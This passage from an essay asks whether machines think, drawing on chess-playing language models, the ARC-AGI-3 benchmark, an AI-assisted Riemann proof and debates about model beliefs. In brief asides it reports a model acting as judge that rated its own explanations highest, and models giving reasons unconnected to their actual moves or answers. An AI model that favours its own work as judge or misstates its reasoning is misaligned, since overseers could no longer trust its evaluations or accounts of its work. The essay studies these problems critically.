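Queen is the strongest player here, but three of the others explain the concepts better, including one rated 875 points lower. The exact order is doubtful because the judge was also one of the competitors and gave its own explanations the highest mark. Still, Bhaskar and colleagues accept that Queen is weak at explaining. They think when it invents a tactical idea that isn't on the board, the error can remain after the merging and reappear in the next round of training.

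When the researchers replaced Leela's network with a written list of the pieces, the system's rating fell from 1782 to 514. They made this comparison straight after the second stage, not with the finished Queen. A rating of 514 also seems to be what their method gives any model that loses every game, because C1-4B has it too. A version that kept Leela's network but skipped the questions about the board got 514 as well. So at that stage the language model needed both Leela's knowledge and training in how to read it.

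Bhaskar and colleagues tried to rule out that Queen merely copies Leela's move and then makes up a reason. In 1,000 positions with at least five moves of nearly equal value, Queen's choice differed from Leela's in 538. This is weak evidence against copying, since even a slightly unreliable copy would often pick a different move when five are about equally good. Another experiment suggests that Queen's strength does not come from good prose. They replaced GPT-5.6-Sol's explanations with stock phrases based on Stockfish's old hand-written evaluation function, and the version with stock phrases was stronger at each of the first four measurements.

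### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

A language model, like a grandmaster, may explain a move with reasons that played no part in choosing it. Researchers can sometimes detect this when the reasons it gives are inconsistent with the move it makes.

Dionisopoulos and colleagues trained a language model with 7 billion parameters in two main ways. One version learned to name the best move immediately. The other learned to write out the best line of play, four to six half-moves long, and then an evaluation. Both versions then went through training that rewarded good answers, during which they reasoned in words before answering. They ended up performing about equally well. But another language model, used as a judge, found that the first version's final answers often had no connection with its reasoning, whereas the second version's answers mostly agreed with its reasoning.

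The researchers suggest that the first version had learned to choose good moves but not to explain its reasons. De Groot's players sometimes couldn't explain a preference either, but the model gave an argument anyway.

Training a model on a sound method is not enough to make it reason well either. Dionisopoulos and colleagues also trained the model on texts that described alpha-beta pruning in words, move by move, with no factual errors, and it got worse.

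A language model's stated reasons may not have produced its move, even when the two agree. C1-4B's rewards depended only on its final move, so that training didn't check whether its explanations were true. It had also learned from explanations written by a model that already had the answers, so those reasons may not have produced the moves either. Ethan Tang cites a more general experiment by Valmeekam and colleagues, in which replacing a model's reasoning with incorrect or incoherent text left its accuracy unchanged or raised it. Bhaskar and colleagues print a shortened example of Queen's output in which the best move comes before the reasons for it. A language model writes one token at a time, so the sentences after the move can't have led to it. Queen's networks may still have taken the same considerations into account before it wrote anything.

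Words that come before a move can affect it. Badanin's network plays in a style that the user describes in a sentence, and one such description raised the share of games in which it castled queenside from 13 to 94 per cent. This is closer to following an instruction than to reasoning. When told to attack at all costs, the network may give up pieces without any plan and lose.

We can also test whether an explanation contains useful chess content, regardless of who or what chose the move, by giving it to another player. Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) did this in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*. Language models described an engine's strategy for 100 puzzles, and players, most of them also language models, tried to solve the puzzles using the descriptions. After each move, the researchers considered several replies by the opponent and continued with the one that the player handled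 worst. The descriptions helped, but players usually did better with the engine's bare list of moves. The names of ideas alone, such as "fork", seldom helped much. A description can evidently sound right and still omit a crucial reply. Measuring whether explanations help players is a better test than asking a judge to rate the prose, although a player could learn from an explanation that had nothing to do with how the move was found.

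### What follows from bad chess, and from good chess

A general model that plays chess badly may still reason well about other things, just as most people who can reason are poor at chess. Language models won medals at the Mathematical Olympiad within weeks of blundering in chess games on Kaggle. Worked solutions are much scarcer in chess than in mathematics, so a model can be good at mathematics while having little experience of chess.

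We can learn more from how a model fails than from its rating. Finding a strong move in a strange position takes skill, but checking whether a move is legal takes only the rules and some care. A model that can state the rules but keeps naming illegal moves is failing at something that should be easy for a careful reasoner, and this counts against it more than losing does. However, the failure is evidence only about that model with that much reasoning, as the difference between the two settings of GPT-5 shows.

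Playing chess well is somewhat better evidence of general ability in a general model than in an engine, because whatever the model uses to find moves might also be available for its other tasks. But C1-4B and Queen got their chess ability from special training, and companies rarely reveal what their largest models were trained on, so we can't tell whether a model's rating of 2201 comes from reasoning or from a lot of practice.

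Chess also doesn't predict success at other games very well. Plomecka and colleagues combined results from ten games, including poker, bargaining and a word game. Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same chess rating, but Fable ranks third across all ten games and Gemini ranks tenth. Claude Opus 5 beat GPT-5.6-Sol at every combinatorial board game in the set except chess.

A comparison within one model avoids much of this difficulty. GPT-5 made far fewer illegal moves when it wrote for longer, and what it had learned about chess can't explain the difference, because its training was the same at both settings. The extra steps evidently contributed to the improvement, even if we can't trust every reason that a model writes down. That improvement is better evidence of step-by-step reasoning in a language model than Queen's 2697, although Queen is a far better player.

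## What would be better evidence that a machine thinks?

The drop in GPT-5's illegal moves is evidence from a single game. People who were unimpressed by Deep Blue have proposed other tests. A good test would be hard to pass without thinking, and critics have worried that a machine could pass by using stored answers, by being built for a single task, by handling symbols without understanding them, or while feeling nothing. The table gives a rough judgement of how well each test addresses these worries.

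| Test | Stored answers | Narrowness | Lack of understanding | Lack of feeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation on any subject | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Writing stories | Partly | Partly | Partly | Only if good stories require feeling |
| Games with unstated rules | Yes, if the games are new | Partly | Partly | No |
| Unsolved mathematics | Yes | No | Partly | No |

### Conversation

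Turing replaced chess with conversation as the test. The judge can ask about anything, so a chess engine would fail at once, and a complete table of replies would be too large to build. Language models can now converse on almost any subject, well before the date Turing guessed in 1952, but people still disagree about whether machines think.

Human-sounding answers are weak evidence that a language model thinks, because training on text that people wrote makes a model likely to produce what a person would say, whether or not it understands it. People have reprinted Turing's question about the sonnet and "a winter's day" so often that a model could answer it from memory. An examiner would do better to ask about something nobody has discussed, such as how a familiar checkmate would change if the board had a hole in the middle, and then base the next question on the answer.

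### The story game

The AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord thought chess was too easy as a test of machine thinking and Turing's test still too hard. In *Chess is Too Easy* (MIT Technology Review, 1998), he pointed out that a simple algorithm with enough time could play perfect chess without a mind. He proposed a "story game" instead. A computer and a master storyteller receive the same opening sentence, such as one in which Gregor wakes to find a tentacle where his right arm had been. Each writes a story, and the machine wins if a judge can't tell which story it wrote. Bringsjord limited the stories to fewer than 500 words to give machines a chance.

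He predicted that machines would never win even the short version:

1. To tell a truly compelling story, an author has to experience things from the characters' points of view.
2. That takes consciousness, which no machine will ever have.
3. So no machine will match the best human storytellers.

Bringsjord had built a storytelling program himself. Brutus.1 wrote tales of betrayal at universities, using a mathematical definition of betrayal that he and David Ferrucci of IBM had devised. It couldn't have continued Gregor's story, because it had no information about insect anatomy. In a 1999 contest, according to Grand Text Auto (2008), only 25 per cent of 2,000 voters identified the computer's story. If there were four stories to choose from, voters guessing at random would have done as well. But according to Brown Alumni Magazine (2007), Bringsjord thinks Brutus exposes the limitations of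 computers.

Language models can play the story game that Brutus.1 could not. They can continue Gregor's story, or any other, without being given a definition of betrayal. But if one of them beat a master, anyone who is sure that machines feel nothing would reject Bringsjord's premise that good stories require feeling, just as Hofstadter gave up the belief that chess requires thought. They could explain the win by pointing out that the model learned from a huge number of stories by people who did have feelings. So a win would not show that the machine feels anything unless we had a separate reason to accept Bringsjord's premise.

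Turing's imitation game is more useful when the judge tests for understanding. A story about betrayal makes sense only if the writer keeps track of what each character knows and wants. The judge could ask the machine to write such a story, then ask for a new ending in which the victim knew about the betrayal all along, and check which earlier scenes the machine changes.

### Games with unstated rules

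François Chollet's measure of intelligence rewards learning new skills quickly, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, has built a test around that idea. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares, where the player can press a few keys or click on a square. Nobody explains the rules, what the keys do or what counts as winning, so players have to find out by trying things. In one game, for example, gravity can pull the player upwards, and clicking on a green support removes it.

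The first level of each game is easy, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned. The games rely on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity, and contain no words or numbers. The foundation checked that a player making random moves would beat a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. It keeps 110 of the games private, so they should not have been in a model's training data.

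To set a human baseline, the foundation recruited 486 members of the public and had ten people try each game. It kept a game only if at least two of the ten finished every level on their first encounter with it. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games means that somebody solved each one, not that a typical person would solve them all.

The score for each level depends on the number of actions the machine took, *a*, and a human baseline, *h*, roughly the median for people who finished that level. The score is (*h*/*a*)², capped for very fast solutions. If the baseline is 10 actions and the machine takes 20, it scores 25 per cent. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels score nothing. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48 per cent on the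 public games.

In March 2026 the best language model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. By November ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 Astra at 100 per cent, using a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent, as the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported that month in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

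### What the gap between the setups means

The setups differ mainly in how much of its earlier work the model can access. In July, OpenAI found that the software in the standard setup deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model still had its past moves and some brief notes, but the software also dropped the oldest moves as the record grew. When OpenAI changed the settings so that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, kept its reasoning and summarised long records, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

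If one of de Groot's grandmasters forgot his analysis after every move, continued from a few scribbled notes and played badly, we would learn as much about his notes as about his chess. For the same reason, a low score on the standard setup is weak evidence that a model can't work out unfamiliar rules. A high score on that setup is more impressive because the model also has to judge which discoveries are worth writing down. A model that finished every game but used 19 per cent more actions than the baseline would score about 70 per cent, so that score doesn't necessarily mean that a model failed 30 per cent of the games.

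It is less clear how much of the perfect score is due to the model. A *harness* is the software around a model that passes it information and manages its memory. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects to how people reported a similar result for GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with an adapted one. But the adapted harness preserves only what the model has already worked out, and it contains no rules for the secret games. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same kind of memory when it scored 38.3 per cent on the public games, which are easier. So the harness can't fully explain the result, and the newer model must be better at something.

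A high score is weaker evidence that a machine thinks if people wrote its harness with particular games in mind. One such harness, from Duke University, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another, so the Duke researchers had evidently done some of the thinking.

TNW also reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 per cent on the adapted setup even with its reasoning effort set to "none", so we can't attribute its success mainly to long private reasoning. The model could still carry useful conclusions from one turn to the next, and a network can calculate several moves ahead before it produces any output, as Leela's does in chess.

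A more serious worry is that companies could generate thousands of similar games and train their models on them. The ARC Prize Foundation thinks something like this happened with its earlier puzzles, because Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' colour code in its reasoning when nobody had mentioned it. If it has happened again, success shows that a model can handle a new game of a familiar kind. That is more than a chess engine, whose programmers give it the rules, can do, but less than a general ability to learn. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* does not treat the result as proof of general intelligence, because the games are predictable and have fixed goals, unlike most of life.

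### How people and models work out the rules

These games also let researchers compare players' methods, much as de Groot did with chess. For *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), Liu, Warrier and colleagues asked 64 people to think aloud while playing the public games. They compared 144 successful attempts with published records of language models playing the same games.

The people and the models both used analogies. One person took an object for a teleport pipe from the Mario games, tried it and dropped the idea, while a model compared another game to peg solitaire. Both also tested guesses and gave up mistaken ones. People corrected 11 of their 15 false conclusions about the rules, and the models corrected 451 of 593 in their successful attempts.

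People explored without a particular guess in mind more often than the models did, and they were more likely to describe a rule loosely. One person said that an enemy followed their path, and planned to lead it on a detour without working out how long it waited before moving. A model playing the same game listed the five rows on an enemy's patrol and the number of moves in a round trip. Loose descriptions appeared in half of the human attempts and 14.3 per cent of the models'.

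The comparison depends on what people and models put into words, and another language model did most of the sorting, though people checked samples and found few errors. A stated reason may also have had no effect on the move. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that would make this easier to test. The system scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard using an open model. Its agents test a guess with a few actions, then record confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files they consult later. A researcher could change one recorded rule and see whether the agent's next actions change accordingly. If they did, the record would be part of how the agent chooses its actions.

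### Mathematics and "it only searched"

The Riemann hypothesis is a statement from 1859 about a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. Nobody had proved it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's language model, Claude, had found a proof. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A group of independent mathematicians ran several checkers on the proof and announced the next day that all the steps were valid.

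Claude could not have looked up this proof, because there was none to find. Newman thought the doubtful cases would begin with a machine whose mathematical ideas were better than random, and Claude's appear to be much better than that.

A proof in Lean resembles a board game, because exact rules determine which steps are legal and the checker detects a win. Someone could therefore still say that the machine only searched. But no machine could find the proof by trying possible texts blindly. Even with only two choices at each line, there would be about 10 to the power of 5.1 million texts of that length, compared with Shannon's 10¹²⁰ games of chess.

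Blind search was never enough for chess either, but mathematics has no method as simple as alpha-beta pruning, which needs an opponent and a way to score unfinished positions, such as counting material. An unfinished proof has no comparable score. The nearest substitute is to divide the problem into smaller claims, called *lemmas*, and check each one separately. If a proof needs 1,000 lemmas and each takes 1,000 attempts, the total is a million attempts, which is easy for a computer. But somebody has to think of lemmas that are true and useful, and the checker doesn't supply them. If Claude found them, it was searching in the selective way that Newell and Simon called thinking, and "it only searched" would be equally true of a human mathematician.

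Claude is also a general model that can discuss both poetry and prime numbers, so the complaint about Deep Blue's narrowness does not apply to it. The proof was not an isolated stroke of luck for AI, either. De Toffoli and Duede report in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that OpenAI released hundreds of solutions to open problems in October.

It is harder to say how much credit Claude deserves. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", which suggests that Alpöge contributed more at earlier stages, perhaps by choosing the direction. Anthropic published an annotated record of Claude's work on an earlier, smaller result about the same function, but it leaves out the model's private reasoning. A full record would help settle who had which ideas.

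### A proof nobody understands

Alpöge also tried to produce a readable version of the proof. It ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", as Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

De Toffoli and Duede argue that this matters a great deal. For most of history, people who proved a theorem had to grasp the ideas that made it true and could share those ideas with others. The Riemann proof gives mathematicians certainty without insight. That is a fair complaint about what people have gained from the proof, but it doesn't settle what Claude understands. A proof that nobody can follow might come from a machine with no grasp of the subject, or from one that has found something and can't explain it.

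The failed write-up somewhat supports the first possibility, since someone who sees why a theorem is true can usually give the main idea in a few pages. But Claude may simply be better at proving than at explaining, just as Queen plays chess better than it explains it. Other AI proofs have been easier to follow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have unpacked an October proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis. If they can also extract a short central idea from the 17 million lines, it will be harder to believe that Claude reached the proof by accumulating unrelated steps. Even then, people might be seeing an idea in the result that played no part in the search, just as they find patterns in endgame tables that no one planned.

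### Apple's puzzles

A machine's failures can also be evidence. In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025), a paper from Apple, argued that models trained to reason at length have a basic weakness. It compared these models with similar ones that answered directly, using four kinds of puzzle whose size could be adjusted. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

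The models that answered directly did as well as the reasoning models, or better, on small puzzles. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds failed completely on large ones. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning at length delays this failure but doesn't prevent it.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) attacked the design within days. Its acknowledgements credit Claude Opus, a language model, with the bulk of the writing, which doesn't affect whether the criticisms are right. It made three main points:

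- *Length of the answer.* A tower of *N* disks takes 2^*N* − 1 moves, so 15 disks take 32,767. A model may run out of room to write them all, even if it knows the method.
- *Impossible puzzles.* In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under certain restrictions. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, there is no solution, but the researchers counted the models' answers as failures.
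- *The measure of difficulty.* The Tower of Hanoi has a long solution, but a short rule generates it. The number of moves is therefore a poor guide to how much reasoning a puzzle needs.

The comment concludes that a test should distinguish "reasoning from typing". One way is to ask the model for a short program that prints the moves, which it can write only if it has the method. Most people would make a mistake writing out the 1,023 moves for ten disks, and we wouldn't infer that they didn't understand the rule.

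These criticisms undermine the claim of a general collapse, but they don't explain every failure. One model solved a five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. That crossing has a solution, and the model had room to write it out. Perhaps the Tower of Hanoi is much more common in the text that models learn from. If so, the result resembles the difference in performance on familiar and unfamiliar chess positions.

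The experiment also tested models from early 2025 that had to write out every move. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra, in one setup that let it run code, wrote its own programs for a maze game, including one that modelled the moving guards and another that checked its predictions against what happened. So a collapse in one generation of models, working without tools, is not good evidence of a permanent limit.

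### Do language models have beliefs?

Some philosophers think we already have enough evidence. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever start with what people ordinarily say about ChatGPT, such as that it answered a question or suggested a recipe. They argue that these descriptions are literally true and imply others, since answering questions requires knowledge, knowledge requires belief, and making suggestions requires intentions. They conclude that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" (quoted in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, 2026). They leave consciousness out of the argument.

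Cappelen and Dever reject the reply that ChatGPT is just predicting the next word, because a low-level description can be correct without ruling out a higher-level one. McDermott said something similar about the blind parts of Deep Blue. Their argument is weaker at its starting point, since we also say that a pocket calculator gives the answer to 7 × 8, and nobody infers that it believes anything. They therefore need a reason to take "answers" literally for ChatGPT and loosely for the calculator. The best reason is probably that ChatGPT can take follow-up questions, connect one answer to another and correct itself.

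A middle position is that a chatbot's sentences might be meaningful even if there were no beliefs behind them, just as people's words still mean something when they say things they didn't mean. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* gives the example of a doctor who does this by accident.

The best-known sceptical argument comes from the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who in 2020 imagined a clever octopus that taps an underwater cable between two people on separate islands. The octopus learns which messages usually follow which, then cuts the cable and replies in place of one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other person is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it has no useful answer because it has never connected the words to sticks or bears. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language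 cannot learn its meaning.

The argument depends on how much a system can learn about the world from text. The Othello network received only lists of moves and built a working model of the board, so form alone can reveal the situation behind it. But an Othello board has 64 squares and exact rules, and the world is far messier. Language models, however, learn from vastly more text than the octopus overheard, including many descriptions of sticks and bears, and they now give sensible advice about both. A sceptic can reply that the models still have no contact with real sticks or bears. That may be true, but the octopus example was persuasive mainly because the octopus could not give such advice in the emergency.

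*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) examines two common arguments against attributing minds to language models. One is to show that a model's abilities break down when the task changes slightly, as Apple's researchers tried to do. The other is to explain its behaviour by another cause, such as training to imitate people. The paper finds neither decisive, because a breakdown may affect only some abilities, and a system trained to imitate might acquire beliefs in the process. It therefore allows us to credit models with knowledge, beliefs and desires in an undemanding sense, but advises much more caution about consciousness. That caution is sensible, because a model trained on human writing can describe how it feels to lose a queen whether or not it has ever felt that way.
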